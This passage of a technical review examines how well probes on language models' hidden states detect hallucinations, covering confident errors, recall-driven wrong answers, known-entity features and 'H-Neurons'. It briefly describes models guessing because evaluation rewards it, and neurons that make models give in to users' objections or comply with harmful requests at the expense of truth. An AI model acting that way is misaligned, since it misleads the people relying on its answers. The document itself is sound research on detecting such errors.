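Probes trained on short trivia answers transferred poorly to long answers, where their AUCs were about 0.10 lower than those of probes trained on long answers. Probes trained on long answers had AUCs less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short answers. Short answers are much easier to label, but training on them alone to avoid the work of checking long texts makes probes worse at detecting errors in long answers.

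### Reading one model's text with another model

A probe can detect errors in one model's text from the hidden states of another model reading it. Obeso and colleagues had each of five models process the others' answers and applied a probe to the reading model's hidden states. The AUC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the answers were the reading model's own.

If a probe can use Llama's hidden states to detect that Mistral invented a name, the signal can't depend on anything that happened inside Mistral as it produced the name. The signal may reflect whether the name fits what Llama has learned. Larger models made better detectors, which is consistent with this explanation, although their probes also had more adjustable parameters.

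*Grounding Probes* (2026) uses this approach for commercial models whose hidden states outsiders cannot see. An "observer" model processes the text, and a probe uses the observer's hidden states to detect hallucinations. On one existing set of question-answering examples, the AUCs were 0.84 to 0.94. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of hallucinations it catches, was 0.76 overall but about 0.40 for two models that hallucinated only about 10% of the time. The paper does not compare the observer with a probe on the writing model's own hidden states, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost, if any, by using an observer.

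### Model size

Most of these experiments used small models. Orgad, Servedio and Singh tested models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the 2026 experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Miftakhova and Zaytsev used models with fewer than 10 billion. Servedio and colleagues suggest that larger models might do better than the two they tested.

Obeso and colleagues provide the only direct comparison with a much larger model. On long factual answers, the linear probe's AUC was 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B. On short trivia answers, token entropy was slightly better than the probe for the small model (0.94 versus 0.92) but clearly worse for the large one (0.84 versus 0.95). Two models are too few to establish a trend, and these come from different releases of Llama, so the change may have causes other than size.

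## Wrong answers that a model gives with high confidence

If a model's wrong answers always came with low confidence, its output confidence would be enough to identify them, and nobody would need to read its hidden states. Some wrong answers probably do come with low confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess when uncertain because training and evaluation reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points more on average than "I don't know".

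A guess of this kind should leave signs in the output, such as a low probability or a different answer each time the model is asked. Errors without such signs are harder to detect.

### Three measures of output confidence

The first measure is token probability. Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *HIDE and Seek*, describe a common way to combine the probabilities of an answer's n tokens, which is to average their logarithms:

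average = (1/n) × Σ ln P(tokenᵢ)

Suppose a name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.98. The average log probability is −0.33, equivalent to a probability of 0.72 per token. But the model was only 40% confident in the first token, and the other two just completed the name. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured confidence from only the first token of the answer, because they observed that later tokens often have high probabilities whether or not the answer is right.

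Stated confidence is the rating a model gives when a user asks how sure it is. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions often give high ratings to wrong answers. Such ratings are of little use for ranking answers by how likely they are to be right. If a model stated 95% for 90 of 100 right answers and 80 of 100 wrong ones, and 60% for the rest, the AUC would be 0.5 + (0.90 − 0.80)/2, or 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

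The third measure, semantic entropy, uses agreement among several answers to the same question. It has three steps:

1. Sample a number of answers, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. Group the answers by meaning, so that "Sydney" and "It's Sydney" count as the same answer. A second, smaller model usually does this by judging whether one answer implies another.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the answers are spread over more meanings.

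In its simplest form, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Simhi and colleagues used a version that works with the model's probabilities instead of counting answers. In a hypothetical example, we ask four models for the capital of Australia ten times each:

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Canberra ten times | 0 |
| Sydney ten times | 0 |
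| Canberra five times, Sydney three times, Melbourne twice | 1.03 |
| Ten different cities | 2.30 |

The second model is wrong every time, but all its answers fall into one group. That group's share is 1, and ln 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0, the same as for the model that is always right. Among questions with an entropy of zero, semantic entropy gives right and wrong answers the same score, so its AUC is 0.5.

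### Errors on questions that the model can answer

A model might be confident in a wrong answer because its training data contained the mistake. Simhi and colleagues excluded such cases and looked for confident errors on questions that the model could answer correctly. They tested versions of Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with 7 to 27 billion parameters on questions from the TriviaQA and Natural Questions datasets.

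To establish that a model had the knowledge to answer a question, the researchers gave it three example questions with answers, followed by the test question. The model generated six answers, one by choosing the most probable token at each step and five with mild randomness. The researchers kept the question only if all six answers exactly matched the answer key.

They then asked the same question after two other introductions. One imitated a child who wanted help with a school project. The other, which contained deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, who needed only half marks to pass a hard test. Only one example question followed each introduction, so the prompts changed in more than tone.

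Even a harmless introduction to a prompt can change a model's answer. In *HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), Llama 3.1 changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox when it was asked to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

Such changes are uncommon. With the child's introduction, the base Mistral model gave wrong answers to 3.5% of the TriviaQA questions it had previously answered correctly (691 wrong, 18,916 right).

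The follow-up also tested whether these errors differ from ignorance. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones, then added a multiple of the difference to the model's hidden states as it answered, a method called steering. Steering corrected 13–21% of errors on TriviaQA questions that the model had answered correctly six times, but only 5–7% of errors on questions it had never answered correctly.

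Steering adds no new facts to the model, so the corrected answers must have come from what it had already learned. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of error. However, if the model reliably produces an answer under one introduction, that answer may be easy to restore under another, so some of the difference may not depend on the particular steering direction.

### How confident the confident errors are

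To decide which errors counted as confident, Simhi and colleagues chose the threshold T that gave the smallest value of

wrong answers above T + right answers below T

They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which was the more cautious choice. With the natural proportions, right answers would have dominated the sum and lowered the threshold, so more errors would have counted as confident.

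Between 10% and 40% of the errors were made with confidence above the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of confidence. For the base Mistral model with the child's introduction, the threshold was a probability of 0.5. About 140 of the 691 errors (about 20%) were above it, or 0.7% of the questions the model could answer.

Any imperfect detector leaves some wrong answers on the wrong side of its best threshold, so a share of this size does not by itself show that confident errors are a separate kind of error. If confidence in right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.88 would leave 20% of the errors above that threshold, and one with an AUC of 0.64 would leave 40%.

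In the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, about 20% of errors had a probability of 0.9 or higher, whereas the most confident 20% of the base model's errors started at 0.5. Training a model to follow instructions may therefore make token probability a worse warning of errors. A larger model didn't remove the problem, since Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters was about as confident in its errors as the version with 9 billion, or slightly more so.

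Four of the examples that Simhi and colleagues give as confident errors show how the labels can go wrong:

| Question | Answer key | Model's answer | Probability | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who published the third *Harry Potter* book? | Scholastic Inc | J.K. Rowling | 0.99 | About 0 |
| What gas does concentrated hydrochloric acid give off? | Hydrogen chloride | Hydrogen gas | 0.98 | About 0 |
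| Which actress played the mother in *Lost in Space*? | June Lockhart | Molly Parker | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| What is the measure of the number of species in an area? | Biodiversity | Species richness | 0.31 | 0 |

The first two answers are wrong. But Molly Parker did play the mother in the 2018 remake of *Lost in Space*, and "species richness" is the usual term in ecology for the number of species in an area. The last example also has a probability of only 0.31, which most people would not consider high.

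Right answers that are mistakenly marked wrong make up a larger share of confident errors than of all errors, because models tend to give right answers with high confidence. Suppose 5 of 100 supposed errors are really right, and that 80% of right answers but only 16% of true errors are above the confidence threshold. Then 4 of the mislabelled answers and about 15 of the true errors would count as confident, so the share of mislabelled answers would rise from 5% to about 21%.

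To prevent this, Simhi and colleagues removed answers that contained a synonym of the correct answer or nearly matched its spelling, which eliminated 10–45% of the apparent errors. For the follow-up, they checked 40 random errors by hand and found only one that was essentially right. But they drew that sample from all errors, not just the confident ones, where mislabelled answers would be concentrated.

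To test whether confident errors were just noise, the study also compared those that occurred with the child's introduction and those that occurred with the Alice and Bob story. For the instruction-trained Mistral on TriviaQA, 36% of the questions with a confident error in either condition had one in both, compared with 8% for randomly chosen sets of errors. The overlap for the least confident errors was 14%, also higher than for random sets, so some of the stability comes from questions having similar confidence under both introductions. The higher overlap for confident errors still suggests that many of them are repeatable.

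Simhi and colleagues tested three detectors that use only the output: token probability, the diversity of sampled answers, and the average improbability of those answers. All three missed a considerable share of the errors, and diversity did worst. This was expected, since a detector that relies on low confidence cannot flag errors that the model makes with high confidence.

### What hidden states add to the output

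To measure what hidden states add, researchers need to build a strong detector from the output alone, then give it the hidden states too and see how much the AUC rises. Li, Ma and Wang did this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), testing Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on questions about cybersecurity.

In the open-ended task, the model read the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its identifier from a public catalogue. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist. In the multiple-choice task, the model chose one of four answers.

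The output detector used five sources of information:

- the identifier or letter that the model gave
- surface features, such as length
- the text of the answer
- confidence, including token probabilities and agreement among samples
- the question

A logistic regression turned each source into a score, and a further logistic regression combined the five scores. Li and colleagues then added a sixth score, from a probe on hidden states about 70% of the way through the model. The AUCs were as follows, with the model's full response included in the output detector for both tasks:

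| Task and model | Output only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Open-ended, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

The probe had its highest AUCs on the open-ended task but added least there, partly because the output detector left little room for improvement. For Llama, the output detector already ranked 97.1% of pairs of right and wrong answers correctly. Using hidden states corrected a net 0.4 percentage points of the remaining 2.9, or about 14%. On multiple choice, it corrected 3.9 of the remaining 23.1 points, or about 17%. The two gains are similar as shares of the possible improvement, although AUC rose by 0.004 on the open-ended task and 0.039 on multiple choice.

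The other reason is overlap. Suppose two detectors are equally good, and their scores follow bell curves with the same separation d′. The best combination of the two has

combined d′ = d′ × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between their scores among right answers alone, and likewise among wrong answers alone. A high correlation means that the two detectors tend to make the same mistakes. If each has an AUC of 0.80, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.19, the formula gives:

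| Correlation (ρ) | Combined AUC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.80 |

The second detector is equally good by itself in every row, but what it adds ranges from 0.08 to nothing.

The gain from hidden states also depends on how thorough the output detector is. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, and when Li and colleagues included those explanations in the output detector, the apparent gain from hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039. When they removed the confidence measures, the gain grew, but the combined detector became worse. A large gain over a weak baseline can therefore make a probe seem more useful than it is.

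The open-ended result may not apply to ordinary factual questions. The same invented identifier could appear in both the training and test data, so a detector could learn to recognise it. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifiers reached an AUC of 0.983. Wrong answers to questions about history or medicine are less likely to repeat in this way. The labels also recorded only whether an identifier existed, not whether it matched the description.

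Li and colleagues improved the Qwen probe by writing a separate sentence stating that each identifier existed and reading the hidden states for that sentence. The probe's AUC rose from 0.944 to 0.978, and its gain over the output detector from 0.0016 to 0.0043. They treat the improvement as small, which it is in absolute terms, but it corrects almost 40% of the pairs that the output detector had misordered. That could matter if the detector has to screen many answers.

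These figures cover all the answers together, so they do not show whether the extra information comes from confident errors or from uncertain ones.

### Failures in long reasoning

Some models write out pages of reasoning before they answer. Subhnil and colleagues examined whether a probe detects some failures in this reasoning better than others. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems.

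For each wrong solution, they went back to several points in the working and had the model continue from each one, usually 8 or 16 times. They then estimated how often the model could still reach the right answer, and sorted the solutions into three types:

- In a capability gap, no more than 10% of continuations succeed from any point, including the start.
- In a PIT, the model can succeed from the start, but after a certain step the success rate never again exceeds 10%.
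- In a near miss, the model can still succeed from the last point tested, although its original answer was wrong.

Hypothetical success rates for one solution of each type might be:

| Type | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PIT | 50% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Near miss | 50% | 38% | 63% | 50% |

In the second row, step 2 might contain a sign error that the model never corrects. A solution would not be a PIT if its success rate dropped to zero but later recovered.

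Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on hidden states to predict whether the final answer was right. Its AUC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the working contained checks or changes of direction, had AUCs of 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was reliable but smaller than 0.05, the minimum they had set in advance for concluding that a probe used information in the hidden states.

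An error counted as missed if the probe gave the solution at least a 50% chance of being right. For the larger model, the probe missed 81% of PITs and 47% of near misses. It missed capability gaps about as often as PITs.

The cut-off makes all the miss rates high because most solutions were right, so a well-calibrated probe would rarely put the chance of success below 50%. But the cut-off does not explain why PITs were harder to detect than near misses. After the researchers controlled for the success rate at the start, the problem's difficulty, the length of the working and the position of the answer, the probe still missed PITs more often than near misses, by 12.5 percentage points for the larger model and 3.7 for the smaller one.

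This pattern suggests that the probe detects some of the same errors as output confidence does. In a near miss, the model sometimes reaches the right answer when it continues from near the end, so sampled continuations would give different answers, which would signal a possible error. In a PIT, nearly all the late continuations are wrong, and they may give the same answer. This is only an inference from the definitions, since wrong continuations can also differ from one another.

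The weakness may come from the training rather than from the hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the success rates of continuations from wrong solutions. For the larger model, the first probe gave a random PIT a better score than a random near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the second. The second probe's training target favours scoring near misses higher, because their success rates near the end are higher by definition. The two probes also differed in other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause of the change. But the result shows that a probe can learn to score PITs as the more serious failures.

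The recordings were also flawed, because for about half of the solutions the hidden state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier one. Correcting this might improve the probes, especially for errors late in the working. The typical PIT became unrecoverable 70–75% of the way through.

### Whether probes catch the confident errors

*HACK* reports the most direct test. Simhi and colleagues used everyday introductions to make six models err on questions they could answer, and found that an average of 9–43% of these errors were confident, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. They then compared how often different detectors caught errors overall and how often they caught confident errors.

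Detectors based on output confidence did well on errors overall but much worse on confident ones. Prompting a model to check its own answers did worst on the confident errors. A linear probe detected them almost as often as other errors. Training a probe on data with the proportion of confident errors raised to 65% improved detection further, and that probe beat the existing methods by 1–5%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to output confidence, because the researchers selected errors that the model made with high confidence. If they had selected errors that the probe missed, the probe would have done worse. The catch rate also ignores false alarms, so a detector that flagged every answer would get a perfect score. However, the researchers reported accuracy on right answers separately. The probe's steady performance still suggests that it measures more than the model's confidence, because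 otherwise its catch rate would have fallen along with those of the other detectors.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) report a test that did not select errors for high confidence. They wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi but add that the person did not formulate special relativity. The model had to choose between the two names. They also asked the model about the relevant facts separately, to check whether it could answer correctly.

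Even large commercial models made errors after answering the relevant factual questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little time for reasoning, chose the wrong scientist for 24% of the 2,925 descriptions. In 61% of these errors, it had answered both of the separate factual questions correctly.

Hu and colleagues tested detectors only on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. On questions where the model knew the facts, three detectors that used hidden states had AUCs of 0.57, 0.67 and 0.73. Three that used disagreement among sampled answers had AUCs from 0.52, for semantic entropy, to 0.59. Hu and colleagues say that the model's errors on these questions are often confident, which would explain why its answers rarely disagreed. The best hidden-state detector was clearly better than all three disagreement measures, but the weakest was no better than the best of them.

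Probes therefore catch some confident errors that output confidence misses, but there is little evidence that they are especially good at it. In *HACK*, a standard probe caught confident errors slightly less often than other errors. Its advantage over output confidence was greatest on confident errors mainly because output confidence did so badly on them. The best AUC in Hu's test, 0.73, is also well below the 0.85 or more that probes have reached on mixed sets of errors. Outside evidence worked much better. When Hu and colleagues gave a fact-checking model both scientists' profiles, it detected errors on the same questions with an AUC of 0.93.

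## Wrong answers produced by the same recall process as right ones

Probes miss many of the wrong answers that a model gives with high confidence. In *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) proposed that this happens because a model can reach a wrong answer through the same recall process that produces right ones, so its hidden states look much the same in both cases. They concluded that models' internal states encode only patterns of recall, not truthfulness.

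A revised version appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026 with a more cautious title, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* According to its subtitle, internal states "mainly reflect" recall rather than truthfulness. The experiments support this claim better than the original claim.

### Three kinds of answer

Cheang and colleagues had models complete sentences about a person, whom they call the subject. They divide the answers into three classes:

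- Correct answers match the facts. Their example is that Barack Obama studied in Chicago.
- Associated hallucinations are wrong answers that depend strongly on what the model has learned about the subject. Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model may answer that he was born in Chicago instead of Honolulu.
- Unassociated hallucinations are wrong answers that depend little on the subject. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may answer that she was born in Portland, a plausible guess for many people.

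The first example happens to be wrong. Obama taught law in Chicago, but he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The city examples are only illustrations. The experiment used facts from the Wikidata database about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. The models were Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral v0.3 with 7 billion.

### Measuring dependence on the subject

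The step within each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens is called attention. To measure how much an answer depended on the subject, the researchers blocked attention to the tokens of the subject's name. They then compared the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the block, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

P is the original probability of each possible token, Q is its probability with the block, and M is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if the block changes nothing and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, if the two sets of probabilities do not overlap at all. A hypothetical example with only two possible answers, A and B, shows the difference between a strong and a weak dependence:

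| Subject | Original probabilities (A, B) | With the name blocked (A, B) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous person | 80%, 20% | 20%, 80% | 0.19 |
| Obscure person | 30%, 70% | 25%, 75% | 0.002 |

The researchers used the average divergence for correct answers as a threshold. A wrong answer above it counted as an associated hallucination, and any other wrong answer as an unassociated one. The 12,293 questions gave these classes:

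| Class | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations were therefore 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's.

A weakness of the measure is that a name can influence an answer even if the model has learned nothing about the person. For example, if the person's name is Japanese, the model is more likely to guess a Japanese first name for the father. Blocking the name would then change the probabilities, and a wrong guess could count as an associated hallucination.

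This was probably uncommon, since associated hallucinations were rare for obscure people. The researchers grouped subjects by their monthly Wikipedia page views, as a rough measure of how often they appear in training data. For Llama, the least and most viewed groups gave these answers:

| Class | Least viewed subjects | Most viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucinations | 1% | 14% |
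| Unassociated hallucinations | 94% | 34% |

Among the most viewed subjects, associated hallucinations made up 29% of the errors. If a detector removed every unassociated hallucination and nothing else, the share of correct answers for these subjects would rise from 52% to 79%, and the other 21% would be associated hallucinations.

### From the subject's name to the answer

Earlier research had found that models recall a fact about a subject in three steps:

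1. Early layers add information about the subject to the hidden states of its name.
2. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the prompt.
3. Late layers use it to produce the answer.

Cheang and colleagues disrupted each step in turn, at different layers, and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. Disruptions that strongly affected correct answers also strongly affected associated hallucinations, but had much less effect on unassociated ones.

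Part of this result follows from the definitions, because the researchers used attention to the subject to separate the two kinds of hallucination. They acknowledge this and argue that the other two disruptions provide independent evidence. But disrupting the hidden states of the name is not fully independent, since information leaves those tokens mainly through attention. The disruption at the last token is better evidence that the two kinds of answer share a process.

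The hidden states of the two kinds of hallucination also differed without any disruption. For associated hallucinations, the vectors for the subject's name were about as long as for correct answers. For unassociated hallucinations, they were up to 5% shorter in Llama's middle layers, which suggests that the model had less information about those subjects.

The researchers measured the cosine similarity between hidden states within each class at the last token of the prompt. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In early layers, the similarity was about 0.9 for every class. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations.

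Information about a particular person makes the hidden state for that question different from those for other questions. Without that information, the hidden state mostly reflects wording that many questions share, such as "The name of the father of". Unassociated hallucinations therefore form a cluster, while associated hallucinations are scattered among the correct answers.

The model's output followed the same pattern. The model concentrated its probability on a few tokens for correct answers and associated hallucinations, so both tended to have high output confidence. It spread its probability over many possible answers for unassociated hallucinations.

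### How detectors score on each kind

The researchers trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations of one kind, then tested them on another 200 of each. They repeated this with five random splits of the data. The average AUCs for Llama were:

| Detector | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state of the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
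| Probe on attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every detector worked well on unassociated hallucinations, even the count of Wikipedia views, which uses no information from inside the model. A probe could therefore get most of its high AUC on these errors by detecting how familiar the subject is.

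For Mistral, the last-token probe had AUCs of 0.63 and 0.92. The paper gives two different sets of Mistral results for the subject probe and for Wikipedia views, but both sets have a large gap between the two kinds of hallucination.

A detector based on agreement among five sampled answers had an AUC of 0.62 for Llama's associated hallucinations and 0.84 for its unassociated ones. Reading hidden states was therefore little better than asking the model several times at detecting associated hallucinations.

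A single AUC for all errors can hide this weakness. Suppose one probe had AUCs of 0.69 and 0.93 for the two kinds of hallucination. With Llama's mix of errors, its overall AUC would be

0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89

which would look impressive even though the probe was poor at detecting one error in six. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two scores separately.

The researchers also trained the models to refuse questions that they would otherwise answer wrongly. The training set paired 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations with refusals, and 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly with its original answers. After training, Llama refused 82% of the new questions that it would have answered with an unassociated hallucination. It refused 28% of those that it would have answered with an associated hallucination and 29.5% of those that it had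 originally answered correctly, so the training did not help it separate associated hallucinations from correct answers.

Training on associated hallucinations instead raised their refusal rate to only 33%. The researchers say this is because the hidden states for these errors lack a common pattern.

### Whether failed probes show that truth is missing

The hidden states still appear to contain some information about truth. The last-token probe's AUC for Llama was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72, well above chance.

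However, some of this AUC could come from how the researchers defined the classes. Associated hallucinations all had above-average dependence on the subject, while correct answers could have any level. If half the correct answers were above the threshold, a probe that detected only this dependence would have an AUC of 0.5 + (1 − 0.5)/2, or 0.75. The attention probe seems the most able to detect this dependence, but its AUC was only 0.58, so the difference in dependence is probably not the whole explanation. Comparing associated hallucinations with correct answers that depend equally on the subject would remove this difference.

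Other probes might also find more. This one used only the final layer and the last token before the answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues got their best results by probing the answer itself and trained on up to five times as many examples.

The overlap between the classes is even weaker evidence that a truth signal is absent. Cheang and colleagues measured it with the silhouette score, which compares an item's average distance from its own class with its average distance from the other class. A score near 1 means the classes are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. For Llama, the score between correct answers and unassociated hallucinations was 0.40, but it was only 0.002 between correct answers and associated hallucinations.

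A silhouette score this low is compatible with a strong signal. If hidden states had 4,096 independent numbers of equal spread, and two classes differed by two standard deviations in just one of them, a probe on that number would have an AUC of 0.92. But the typical distance between two items would be √(2 × 4,096) standard deviations within a class and √(2 × 4,096 + 4) between classes. These distances differ by about 0.02%, so the silhouette score would be about 0.0002.

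A probe's ability to detect a wrong answer also depends on what the model has learned. If a model has never learned where Obama was born, its hidden states don't contain the right answer, so a probe can't use a conflict with it to detect that "Chicago" is wrong. If the model has learned the right answer but a stronger association prevails, its hidden states may contain some trace of the conflict. Simhi and colleagues found many errors on questions that a model could answer correctly when the prompt introduced them differently. Dividing associated hallucinations by whether the model has learned the right answer would show whether probes work better when it has.

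Other evidence suggests that probes can detect more than familiarity. Orgad and colleagues' probe chose between answers to the same question, so the subject was equally familiar in every case. *PARALLAX* reports that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, token probabilities had an AUC of only 0.54, while DRIFT, a probe that uses changes between layers, reached 0.73. Several other methods based on internal states were near chance. These results do not isolate associated hallucinations, but they make it hard to defend the claim that models encode only recall.

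### Features that signal a familiar name

Experiments that change hidden states provide stronger evidence that models use a signal of familiarity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ... + b

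Each d is a direction, often called a feature, and the corresponding a measures how active that feature is. Most of the a values are zero for any one hidden state. The constant b is the same for every hidden state.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got them all wrong. They searched for features that were active much more often for one group than the other, across all four types of entity.

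The best features were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one of them was active for "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented film *20 Angry Men*.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers added each feature's direction to the hidden states of a chat version of the model. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals. For example, the model normally refused a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, but invented an answer with this feature added.

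The features also affected the second step of recall. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced attention to the entity's name in the parts of the model that retrieve facts, even when the entity was well known, while adding the known-entity feature increased that attention. So familiarity can influence both whether the model answers and how much it uses what it has learned about the name.

The experiment shows that the features can change behaviour, but the changes to the hidden states were large, around twice the length of the original vectors, so normal variation in the features may have less effect. The effects on refusal were also weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1.

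Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that helped to separate right from wrong answers before the model gave them, with an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active for statements such as that the cause of a fire was still under investigation, which suggests that it represents missing information. It might therefore fail for an associated hallucination, where the model has plenty of information about the subject but uses the wrong part.

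### How a familiar name leads to an invention

Later experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, suggest how such an error can occur. Features that promote refusal seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. If the model recognises the name in the question, features for known entities suppress the refusal features, and the model answers.

The model replied that it had no record of Michael Batkin when asked which sport he plays. When researchers activated its known-entity features, it named a seemingly random sport.

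The same suppression can occur when the model has learned the name but not the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-entity features were active, though less than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused to answer.

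The answer resembles an associated hallucination because Karpathy works on the kind of AI that the paper describes, although nobody blocked attention to his name to check. Recognising a name does not guarantee knowledge of every fact about the person, so a detector that measured only name recognition would give the same score whether the paper attributed to Karpathy was correct or invented.

These experiments covered only a few selected prompts and needed strong interventions. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, so those features explain only part of how the model decides whether to answer.

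### A few neurons that predict hallucinations

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) may be a counterexample to the recall explanation. It reports that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons can predict hallucinations in several kinds of question. A neuron here is a unit that computes one number and adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the layer's output.

Gao and colleagues had each of six models answer each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They then divided the length of the vector each neuron added by the length of the layer's total output, and averaged this ratio over the tokens of the answer.

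They then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds the sizes of all the weights to the loss and so makes most of them exactly zero. The H-Neurons are the neurons whose positive weights raised the predicted chance of a hallucination.

The table gives the percentage of answers that the classifiers sorted correctly for four of the models, with the result for the same number of random neurons in brackets:

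| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.3, 7 billion | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The classifiers were trained only on trivia questions, so the biomedical results show transfer to another subject area. The results for invented things are less consistent, since Llama 3.1's H-Neurons did worse than random neurons.

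But transfer between subject areas does not show that the neurons detect truth. A model that gets a question wrong ten times out of ten often lacks the relevant knowledge, and missing knowledge may look similar in trivia and in medicine. Questions about invented things are an extreme case, because the model has nothing to recall. The neurons could therefore be tracking recall, which would mainly help detect unassociated hallucinations.

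Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. They do not claim that the neurons simply encode factual errors. When they increased the neurons' activity, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading information, give in to a user's objections and comply with harmful requests, though the effect was not steady in every model and test. Like the known-entity features, such neurons would affect whether a model answers at all.

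Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work with Gemma 3 and a medical version of it, both with 4 billion parameters. They again compared questions a model always answered correctly with questions it never did. Classifiers that used only four to nine of Gemma 3's neurons could predict these errors, though not equally well on every dataset. Their AUCs were 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions that people had typed into a search engine.

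The evidence that the neurons cause hallucinations was much weaker. Switching off nine neurons in Gemma 3 lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so the selected neurons had an effect only about one percentage point larger. If the selected neurons caused errors, one might also expect accuracy to rise when they were switched off. More frequent refusals could explain the fall, because Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong.

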